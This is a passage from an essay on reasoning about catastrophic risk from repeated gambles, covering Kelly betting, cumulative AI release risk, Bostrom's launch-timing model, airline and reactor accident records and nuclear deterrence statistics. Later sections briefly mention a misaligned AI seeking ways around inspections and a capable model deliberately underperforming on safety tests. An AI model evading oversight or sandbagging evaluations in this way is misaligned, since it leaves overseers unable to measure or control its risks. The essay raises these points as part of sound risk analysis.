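The paper's examples show how much depends on deciding which technologies threaten ruin. It accepts nuclear power in small amounts, because engineers have studied the dangers closely and an accident does mostly local damage. But it would severely limit genetically modified crops, because they can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. Those crops have caused no global disaster. By the paper's reasoning, however, a decade without disaster proves little, so it's hard to see what evidence could show that the crops had been misclassified.

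AI fits Taleb and colleagues' description of a systemic danger better than a power station does, because copies of one model run all over the world. They recommend spreading risk across many sources only to the extent that the sources fail independently, and reducing total exposure where they don't. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so dividing AI work among more developers reduces risk less than it seems to.

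### How much risk per release?

The mathematician Olle Häggström applies the argument to AI companies in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Writing in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he saw the decision to release it as a similar gamble with the lives of eight billion people who had not been asked.

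He doesn't demand zero risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he would take very seriously, while a chance of 10^(−30) is too small to matter. Aaronson had proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. He argued that AI might also save people from other dangers.

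Häggström warns against accepting a 2% extinction risk for each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. At 2% per release, the chance of extinction exceeds 50% after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The total risk is lower if the releases share one uncertainty than if each adds a new risk, as with the imaginary SketchyBot. Häggström's historical example involves a shared uncertainty. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists couldn't quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but one harmless test settled the question for similar bombs. More capable AI models are different, because each may bring abilities that earlier ones didn't have.

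Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. He also thinks they need the public's consent, though he sees that medical-style consent would give every person on Earth a veto and so stop most large engineering projects. He asks instead for democratic approval from well-informed voters.

### Is it ever right to bet everything?

People who maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) need not follow Kelly. If each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last, betting everything for ten rounds is better, because it yields $58 on average, compared with about $9 for the Kelly stake. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich.

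Someone who repeatedly bets everything will almost certainly end up poorer than an otherwise identical bettor who follows Kelly. A LessWrong discussion, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, points out that this is no reason for a pure maximiser of expected wealth to envy the Kelly bettor, because a maximiser counts the rare outcome of enormous wealth as worth all the likely losses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly's approach against the economist, who was a well-known critic of it, but lists among its drawbacks that it can recommend extremely large bets. With a 99% chance of winning at even money, for example, the Kelly stake is 98% of your wealth.

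On the other side, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends long-run growth as the better standard, because nobody can go back in time to collect the average over all possible outcomes. It warns that people free to choose any utility function can pick one that justifies recklessness. The usual example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, he and his colleagues thought it right to accept an endless series of double-or-nothing bets for the good of the world. Each extra bet can raise the expected payoff, but someone who never stops betting will lose everything with probability one.

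The case for caution about AI can also be made without Kelly's logarithm. Suppose the value of the future has an upper limit, and that we would reach 90% of it without the gamble. A bet between the best possible future and extinction is then worth taking only if the chance of winning exceeds 90%, so a plain expected-utility maximiser would refuse Alexander's 75% coin. But if the future without the gamble looks bleak, the same reasoning can favour a very risky bet.

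### When refusing the bet is also dangerous

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, now argues that people alive today have bleak prospects without superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successfully aligned superintelligence might cure ageing.

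In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below 97%.

A high acceptable risk doesn't mean that people should launch immediately, because safety research may lower the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting pays as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is larger than the yearly chance of dying before the launch, with a small adjustment for deaths afterwards. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

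(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. The table applies his formula to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Waiting time from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
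| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

In the model, if safety improves very slowly, launching at once is the best choice even with a 50% chance of extinction, because people would die of other causes while waiting. Bostrom also considers a form of risk aversion in which extra years of life are worth less as lives get longer. In the simple launch-or-never case, the degree of aversion he takes from health economics lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, while Kelly's logarithm would lower it to zero.

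These results depend on treating extinction as eight billion individual deaths. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also be read as the expected share of people killed. By the simple calculation, it would then be worth launching a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and gave the survivors their 1,400 years. A civilisation can outlive its members, so it has much less reason to hurry than they do. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 0.1%, an invented figure, and that a successful launch removes it. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, humanity is most likely to survive if it launches when the risk is about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that means waiting 38 years instead of nine. Binder likewise found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors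 should accept larger ones.

Häggström's reply, *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what living people want beyond long and pleasant lives. Häggström thinks few people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Bostrom does say that he is leaving future generations for later work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

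For simplicity, Bostrom's model also assumes just one launch. The surgery comparison works much less well for a series of operations. After a first success, people in his model can already expect 1,400 years of life, so a further launch with a 1% risk of killing everyone would reduce their life expectancy by 14 years. They should refuse unless it offered a large new benefit. Bostrom's reasoning can therefore support one very dangerous gamble without supporting the long series that worries Häggström.

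Their practical advice overlaps a little. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In betting terms, the pause lets people study the system while less is at stake, provided the testing is safe. He warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to secret programmes or less careful countries.

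### What one avoided risk is worth

Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, more than 10^16 lives lie ahead. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. David Thorstad replies in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) that this reduction sounds tiny only because it refers to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years.

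A billion years contains ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is the same in each, it must be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all. Many people who worry about extinction put the present risk above 10% a century, so the risk would have to be more than 50,000 times lower in every century. Thorstad argues that we should judge an action by its effect on the risk in our own century and perhaps the next few, since we can't predictably influence the rest.

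A simple example supports him. At a constant 10% risk per century, humanity would complete nine more centuries on average. Removing only this century's risk would raise the average to ten. The gain is exactly one century whatever the constant risk is. When the risk is higher, removing it for this century improves our chance of survival more, but the future we can expect afterward is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

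Commenters on Thorstad's post replied that the result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of the next ten centuries and then falls to 1 in 100 million per century for the rest of the billion years. Removing this century's risk would then add about 370,000 centuries on average. Thorstad answered, as he usually does, by asking for an argument that the safe period will come, particularly if technology drives the danger and keeps advancing. That is a sound objection to anyone who simply assumes a safe period, but it doesn't show that the risk will stay high.

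The arithmetic of repeated bets still holds. One cautious decision achieves little if the betting then goes on as before. In a series of 35 AI releases, each with a 2% risk of catastrophe, cancelling one release raises the chance of survival from 49% to 50%, while cutting the risk of every release to 0.2% raises it to 93%.

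## Airlines and nuclear reactors: more use, fewer accidents per use

Airlines have reduced the risk per flight while the number of flights grew, and AI developers would have to do the same with deployments. Nuclear operators have also made accidents rarer, but the 2011 Fukushima accident alone may account for more than half the total cost of all nuclear accidents. Both industries measured their exposure, in flights and in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), so their records make it possible to check whether risk per use fell faster than use grew.

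### Jet flights since 1959

The aircraft maker Boeing publishes yearly accident statistics for the world's commercial jets, excluding jets built in China and the former Soviet Union. The table combines Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) with its *2015 Statistical Summary* (2016) and the 2006 edition. Some figures are the difference between two editions' totals. The table counts accidents that killed someone or left the aircraft beyond economic repair.

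| Period | Departures (millions) | Accidents | Per million departures | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1995 | 316 | 628 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 1996–2005 | 177 | 199 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 2006–2015 | 227 | 169 | 0.75 | 17 |
| 2016–2025 | about 285 | 88 | 0.31 | 9 |

The accident rate fell in every period, but the yearly number of accidents hardly changed for more than half a century because safety improved only about as fast as traffic grew. The number then halved in the last decade.

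The rate of fatal accidents alone fell from about 1.1 per million departures between 1959 and 2005 to 0.29 in the following decade and 0.11 in the decade after that. Boeing reports that departures rose by 22% between those two decades, while the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. In the terms used earlier, exposure grew at about 2% a year (g) and the hazard per flight fell at about 9% a year (d). If both trends continued forever, starting from the recent average of three fatal accidents a year, there would be about 40 more fatal jet accidents in total. Society can tolerate that many plane crashes, but if each were a catastrophe, H would be about 40 and humanity would have almost no chance of surviving.

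Other records show the same trend. The official table *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 17 fatal airline accidents in 1960 and three in 2005, when airlines flew seven times as many miles. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), which also counts propeller-driven turboprops, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. According to MIT News, a study co-written by Arnold Barnett of MIT found that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk halved about every nine years.

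Fatal accidents vary so much from year to year that a single year is a poor guide to airline safety. The government table *Worldwide Airline Fatalities* lists seven fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2003 and 23 in 2006. IATA counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, against five-year averages of six and 198. Totals also depend on which accidents are included. Boeing leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025 because its official category was still "unknown". Including it would raise the decade's accident count from 31 to 32, but its 241 deaths on board would increase the decade's death toll by more than a fifth.

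### How one crash makes other flights safer

After a crash, investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders, work out the causes and publish recommendations. If they find a defect in the aircraft, regulators can order every airline that flies the same type to inspect, repair or ground it. One accident can therefore lead to changes on thousands of other aircraft.

The clearest success is the decline in "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew of a working aircraft unknowingly fly it into the ground or the sea. Boeing attributes 3,735 deaths on board to such accidents between 1987 and 2005, more than to any other category. Regulators came to require equipment that compares an airliner's position with a map of the terrain and warns the pilots in time to climb. Boeing's regional tables list only one fatal accident of this kind in the decade to 2025.

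The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of American officials and industry leaders, assigns each fatal accident to one main category. It uses the results to set priorities and to check whether earlier fixes are working. Airlines also learn from events that hurt nobody. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and American regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

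*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a survey of five industries, describes the safety tests an aircraft must pass before regulators certify it. For example, the aircraft must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare such failures are. Since the 2000s, the International Civil Aviation Organization has also expected companies to look for hazards themselves, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and manage the risk.

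The accident figures show that the system as a whole worked, but not how much each part contributed, because these measures arrived alongside better engines, navigation and training. AI may not meet the conditions under which the system worked.

The first condition is that each crash does limited damage. The 31 fatal accidents of 2016–2025 killed 1,181 people, including those on the ground and in other aircraft, but after each crash investigators could still study what happened, regulators could act and airlines could make the repairs.

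The second is that designs change slowly. Boeing's list of jet accidents for 2025 includes a 34-year-old MD-11 and a 46-year-old 727. Accident investigations routinely take more than a year, but their lessons can still be useful because aircraft stay in service for so long.

People must also share what they learn, because an airline in one country can miss a lesson that another country never published. Even aviation falls short here. IATA found that countries had completed reports in line with their treaty obligations for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa the figure was 19%. African airlines also have the highest accident rate, though a shortage of money and good runways could explain both the missing reports and the accidents.

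### What engineers expected of reactors

Airlines have had enough crashes for analysts to estimate the risk by counting them. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that engineers had to calculate the risk by combining the probabilities of the failures that could cause one, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. As Touzet and colleagues recount, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was the first to apply this method systematically to nuclear power.

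Engineers begin with something that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. They draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails, and follow each branch to its end. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They take the probabilities from test results, operating records and expert judgement. Multiplying along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding up all the sequences that end in a damaged core gives the plant's core-damage frequency. A full assessment also estimates how often radiation would escape the containment building and how it would affect people and land outside.

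Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and then depends on two backup generators, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one power cut out of 10,000, so the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. If instead a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the plant loses all power about once in 9,000 years, although neither generator is less reliable. At Fukushima, a tsunami cut off the cooling of three reactors by flooding backup generators and electrical equipment.

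Besides using these calculations, regulators require designers to prove, under pessimistic assumptions, that a plant would survive a fixed list of severe accidents, however unlikely those accidents are. In one, a large coolant pipe breaks and the most important remaining piece of safety equipment also fails. Engineers call this approach deterministic because the plant either passes or fails.

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one such accident. Three accidents have severely damaged a core, or about one per 7,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

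Three accidents are too few to settle whether the estimate was wrong. If it was right, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Counting the five ruined cores separately lowers that chance to about 0.4%, but this treats the three at Fukushima as independent when one wave caused all of them. Also, WASH-1400 studied two American plants, and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different. A rate of 1 in 100,000 across the world's reactors fits the record much less well, since it would produce three or more accidents only about 0.1% of the time.

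Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) report in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that statistical studies have almost always found the engineers' models far too optimistic. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concludes that safety analysis largely underestimates the losses from nuclear incidents, and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes much the same about the industry's claims. Sornette co-wrote all three papers, so they are weaker evidence than three papers by separate teams would be.

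Specialists in risk assessment reply that critics ignore what the models cover. Many assessments include only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant, so their results were never meant to represent the total risk. This partly excuses the method. But floods and earthquakes can also cause accidents, and people living near a reactor need to know the total risk, including from causes the engineers left out.

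### Fewer accidents, then Fukushima

To study reactor accidents less severe than core damage, Wheatley and his co-authors compiled a list of 174 accidents at nuclear plants, mines and other facilities since 1946, and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars. Accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent per operating reactor from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. The rate then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

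The median cost of nuclear accidents above $20 million also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the industry's response to Three Mile Island, which included full control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and a risk model for each plant. But the largest accidents became larger relative to the rest, giving the losses a much heavier tail. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

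This pattern is a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn about catastrophes from smaller failures. By 2010, nuclear accidents had become rarer and typically much less costly, yet the most expensive accident in the industry's history happened in 2011. Wheatley and his co-authors estimate a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly within 50 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous.

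They also found signs that the worst accidents behave differently from the others. The four largest measured radiation releases form a cluster well above the rest, as if accidents run out of control once they pass a certain point. The researchers call such outliers "dragon kings". The finding is a reasonable warning but not an established law, because it comes from only 15 releases and narrowly passes the usual statistical test. The evidence for a similar break in financial costs is weaker.

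There are good reasons to question the data. The researchers searched English-language sources, including press reports and company documents, so they probably missed many smaller accidents outside English-speaking countries. Their costs combine property damage with evacuation, fines, lost electricity and $6 million for each death, so an accident looks worse if the government orders a larger clean-up. As they acknowledge, better reporting could also explain part of the fall in the median cost. When operators disclose more small accidents, the median falls even if safety hasn't improved. In the 2012 paper's smaller database, recorded incidents rose from 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island to 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl. More reactors were running by then, but more people were also looking for safety problems.

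None of this changes the main finding much. If Fukushima cost only half as much as the researchers estimated, it would still make up 43% of the total. The forecast of the next such disaster is much less reliable, because it depends on the exact shape of a tail they fitted to 59 accidents.

Some nuclear experts object to any forecast of this kind. They argue that past accidents are a poor guide to future ones because every reactor is different and the industry repairs each weakness that an accident exposes. The objection has some merit, because accidents have changed how reactors are designed. After the core of a small experimental reactor in Idaho melted in the 1950s, designers adopted the rule that a reactor's physics must slow the reaction as its power rises. The 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain led to multiple barriers against the release of radiation, and Fukushima is pushing designers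 towards cooling that works for long periods without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of people and companies that also learn from their mistakes. The accident rate has been roughly level since Chernobyl despite all the repairs, which gives their answer some support.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most AI failures so far resemble airline accidents more than the Fukushima disaster. They happen one at a time, do limited damage, and can be investigated afterwards. AI companies have an advantage over airlines when they run a model on their own servers, because they can correct or withdraw it for every user within hours, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

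The difference in speed is harder to overcome. Airlines took about nine years to halve the risk per boarding, while their traffic grew by a few percent a year. If AI use doubled every year and developers reduced the risk per use only as fast as airlines did, the total hazard would rise by about 85% a year.

People may well learn from common, visible mistakes faster with AI systems than with aircraft, because they learn from use and AI systems accumulate use much faster. For rare and complicated failures, the time people need to find the cause could matter more than the number of uses. If an AI company took as long as air-crash investigators do, it would often replace the model before finishing its report.

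Aircraft of the same type share flaws, as do copies of an AI model. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The same software brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia less than five months later, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after that second crash. The two crashes killed 346 people. Because the flaw was dangerous only when a sensor gave a false reading, the aircraft crashed one at a time, and regulators could ground the rest before they crashed too. Copies of an AI model that all misbehaved at once would be more like the three reactors at Fukushima.

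Boeing's accident statistics also exclude sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action, so the falling accident rate doesn't show that airlines have become better at handling deliberate attacks. Some deliberate threats are growing. IATA counted 193% more reports of false satellite-navigation signals in 2025 than in 2023, and 67% more reports of jamming.

A misaligned AI might look for ways around an inspection, which makes it more like a hijacker than a worn-out part. Of the five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, cybersecurity is probably the closest match in this respect, and it has no long record of falling risk like the airlines'. Attackers adapt to each new defence, so models built on past attacks go out of date quickly, and companies often keep their losses secret.

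### What the survey recommends for AI

Touzet and her co-authors think AI developers should adopt the reactor engineers' approach. Developers would write out step by step how a system could cause harm, and estimate the probability and severity of each sequence, allowing for causes that several steps share. They would repeat this as they learned from tests and incidents. According to the survey, companies now mostly measure what their models can do. A model's score on a hacking test is useful, but it is little help in predicting how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do.

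The survey outlines a system in which regulators would require this work, independent experts would check it, and regulators would compare the results with risk limits set in advance. It leaves the level of those limits to democratic decision.

The other recommendation is to combine probabilities with firm guarantees, as all five industries do to some degree. Banks calculate their likely losses, but regulators also make them show they could survive a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, goes furthest by certifying a submarine only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and test results. It doesn't accept a calculation that flooding is unlikely. Touzet and her co-authors want the same kind of proof for the worst AI risks, and they say the probability of some outcomes must be zero.

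No industry in the survey has eliminated accidents. A deterministic test covers only the accidents on its list, and the tsunami that struck Fukushima was more than twice as high as the one the plant's operator had prepared for. Such a list would be much harder to write for AI. Touzet and colleagues point out that general-purpose models can behave in too many ways for anyone to name all the credible accidents, that models sometimes find ways around rules, and that nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. Developers also know little about how a model trained on data reaches its decisions, whereas engineers understand a reactor from physical laws.

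They therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, developers would have to rely on estimated probabilities. The survey warns that these estimates could become less reliable as AI improves, because a capable model might deliberately do badly on the tests used to make them.

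## Nuclear deterrence: what decades of survival prove

Reactor engineers can compare their calculations with a few serious accidents, but analysts of nuclear war have almost nothing to compare theirs with. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The 81 years without another attack could mean that deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) is very safe, or that the world has been lucky.

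A full-scale nuclear war might leave enough survivors to rebuild, so it wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe in the strict sense. But it would be close to an absorbing state for the countries that fought it, and no government can plan on using the lessons of one such war to prevent another.

### Crises multiplied by the chance of escalation

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, applied the reactor engineers' approach to deterrence. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) describes a four-step path: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. He considered only crises over Cuba, so he meant his risk estimate as a lower bound.

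*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports Hellman's estimate of the yearly risk. He found three events in about fifty years that could have led to a Cuban crisis, or 6% a year: the American missiles sent to Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three, or 33%, did lead to a crisis. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. Multiplying the three numbers gives a yearly risk of nuclear use between 0.2% and 1%. His published range for full-scale war, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, implies a 10% to 50% chance that nuclear use escalates to full-scale war.

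In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman simplifies the method. He merges the first two steps into one rate of major crises, because fewer guesses leave less room for error, and he estimates the annual risk only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because at that rate sixty years would pass without a nuclear war only one time in 400, as Hellman (2022) calculates in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because deterrence would then typically last about a thousand years. The world had one crisis as bad as 1962 in the 66 years he considers, so a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and he doubts that we would survive them all. That leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. Over an 85-year life, this range gives a 25% to 92% chance of a nuclear war.

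Hellman's case against the low figure is weaker than his case against the high one. In 2022 he put the chance that a crisis like 1962 becomes a full-scale war at more than 10%. One crisis every 66 years, each with a 10% chance of war, comes to 0.15% a year. President Kennedy reportedly thought the odds of war in 1962 were between one in three and even, which would give 0.5% to 0.8%. Such crises alone would give 1% a year only if two in three ended in war. Hellman would add lesser crises, such as Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, but their chance of escalating is even harder to judge. A few tenths of a percent a year fits his evidence at least as well as 1%.

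Other estimates vary much more. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) estimated a greater than 50% chance of nuclear war over the historical period it studied. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a Wikiversity page that collects such estimates, converts this to 1.4% a year. It also lists a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues with a range from 0.0001% to 7%. The risk can't have been a constant 7% a year, since that would have made a war in the past seventy years 99% likely. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability close to zero.

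Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, mapped 14 ways a war could start and listed 60 historical incidents. They declined to estimate the probability because they thought any figure would involve a lot of guesswork and probably be badly wrong.

### Near misses

Hellman uses the Concorde to show how to learn from near misses. The supersonic airliner had no fatal crash until July 2000, but its tyres failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the 2000 crash, a tyre burst on debris, a fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. The first two steps had already happened many times, so engineers could have seen the danger before anyone died. Hellman wants analysts to learn from nuclear crises as engineers could have learned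 from those tyre failures.

Two of the best-documented incidents took place on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes how, in one of them, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The US government had told the Soviet government about the charges, but nobody had told the captain, Valentin Savitsky. He couldn't reach Moscow by radio and thought war might have begun. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried nuclear weapons. According to a crew member, Savitsky ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of using it.

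On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights had made it hard for its pilot, Charles Maultsby, to steer by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The US Air Force sent two F-102 fighters to escort him home, and because of the crisis they carried nuclear missiles instead of conventional ones. Each F-102 pilot was alone in the cockpit and physically able to fire them. Maultsby ran out of fuel but glided out of Soviet airspace before the American and Soviet fighters met. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

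A third incident happened when there was no crisis. On 9 November 1979, staff at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistook a training tape for a real attack. The alarm reached the president's national security adviser in a 3 a.m. call. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip set off another false alert.

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky, because several times one person's judgement, often against orders or procedure, prevented disaster. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, looked at 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents but concluded that the people in charge were careful, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, likewise suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since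 1962.

The B-59 incident can support either side. A safeguard seems to have worked, since launching the torpedo required three officers to agree and one objected, but the other three submarines in the squadron required only two. The facts are also disputed. Baum and colleagues note that in some accounts Savitsky lost his temper but never came close to launching. Hellman suggests a 25% chance that the torpedo would have been used, partly because one of the two officers in the argument wanted to fire, but a single argument is weak evidence for estimating a probability.

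People in the room with Kennedy disagreed just as widely. Kennedy put the risk of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of nuclear war at one in 100.

### The rule of three

The number of years without a nuclear war sets an upper limit on the annual risk. If each year independently carries a small risk p, the chance of n years without a war is about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure, which they call the rule of three.

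After 81 years without nuclear war, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is about 3/81, or 3.7%. If the risk had been higher than that every year, there would have been at least a 95% chance of a war by now. The probability that the true risk is below 3.7% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe beforehand. Hellman starts counting in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, which gives 71 years and a bound of 4.2%.

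| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record almost rules out an annual risk of 10% but hardly distinguishes among the last three rows. It is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who initially thought those two rates equally plausible should still give 1% about a one-in-three chance. Yet a war in the coming century is more likely than not at 1% and fairly unlikely at 0.1%.

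A longer list of near misses doesn't solve this problem. If 60 incidents have all ended without a war, then by the rule of three each had at most about a 5% chance of causing one. Sixty incidents in 81 years is 0.74 a year, so the bound on the annual chance of war is 3.7%. With only the 13 incidents that Lewis and colleagues studied, the bound per incident rises to 23%, but incidents are less frequent and the annual bound is again 3.7%. Adding near misses to the list raises the rate of incidents and lowers the bound on each one's chance of causing a war, and the two effects cancel. The list improves the estimate only if we can judge from other evidence how close each incident came to disaster, as engineers could with the Concorde's fuel tanks. Lewis and Tertrais disagree about how close the nuclear incidents came.

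For AI, the same rule means that 100 model releases without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 3% per release. At 3%, the next 100 releases would carry a 95% chance of catastrophe. A clean record of any length can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a risk that would make catastrophe almost certain over an equally long future. Keeping the total risk at Häggström's 2% over 35 releases requires a risk below 1 in 1,700 per release. To show this from their record alone, developers would need about 5,100 releases without a catastrophe.

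All the copies of a model share its flaws, so a billion safe uses count as far fewer than a billion independent trials. Counting uses instead of releases therefore doesn't establish the bound of three in a billion per use that a billion independent trials would give.

Later releases must also resemble earlier ones for a safe record to predict their risk. If the first hundred models were too weak to take over, none of them tested what a stronger model would do. Deterrence has a milder version of this problem, because weapons, warning systems and rivalries keep changing. The online post *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argued that this risk had fallen. A commenter agreed that warning systems have probably become more reliable, but thought that China's move towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands, had raised the risk of an accident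 by at least half. In October 2022 Hellman estimated that the war in Ukraine had raised the danger from one round of Russian roulette every fifteen years to one round a year, or from about 1% to 17% a year. Even at the higher rate, the chance of getting through three years safely would be 58%.

### Observer selection

Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence of safety at all. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so people will always find that they have survived, however dangerous their world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that would leave no observers.

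Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out a simple model of this. Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption strikes half of all inhabited planets in some period, and that only a tenth of the planets it strikes still have observers afterwards. Of 200 planets, 100 escape the eruption. Another 100 are hit, and ten of those keep their observers. That leaves 110 planets where someone can study the past, and only ten of them, or 9%, have an eruption to find. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times higher. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the ratio is

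(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q.

As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković concludes that the past is no guide to events that nobody could survive.

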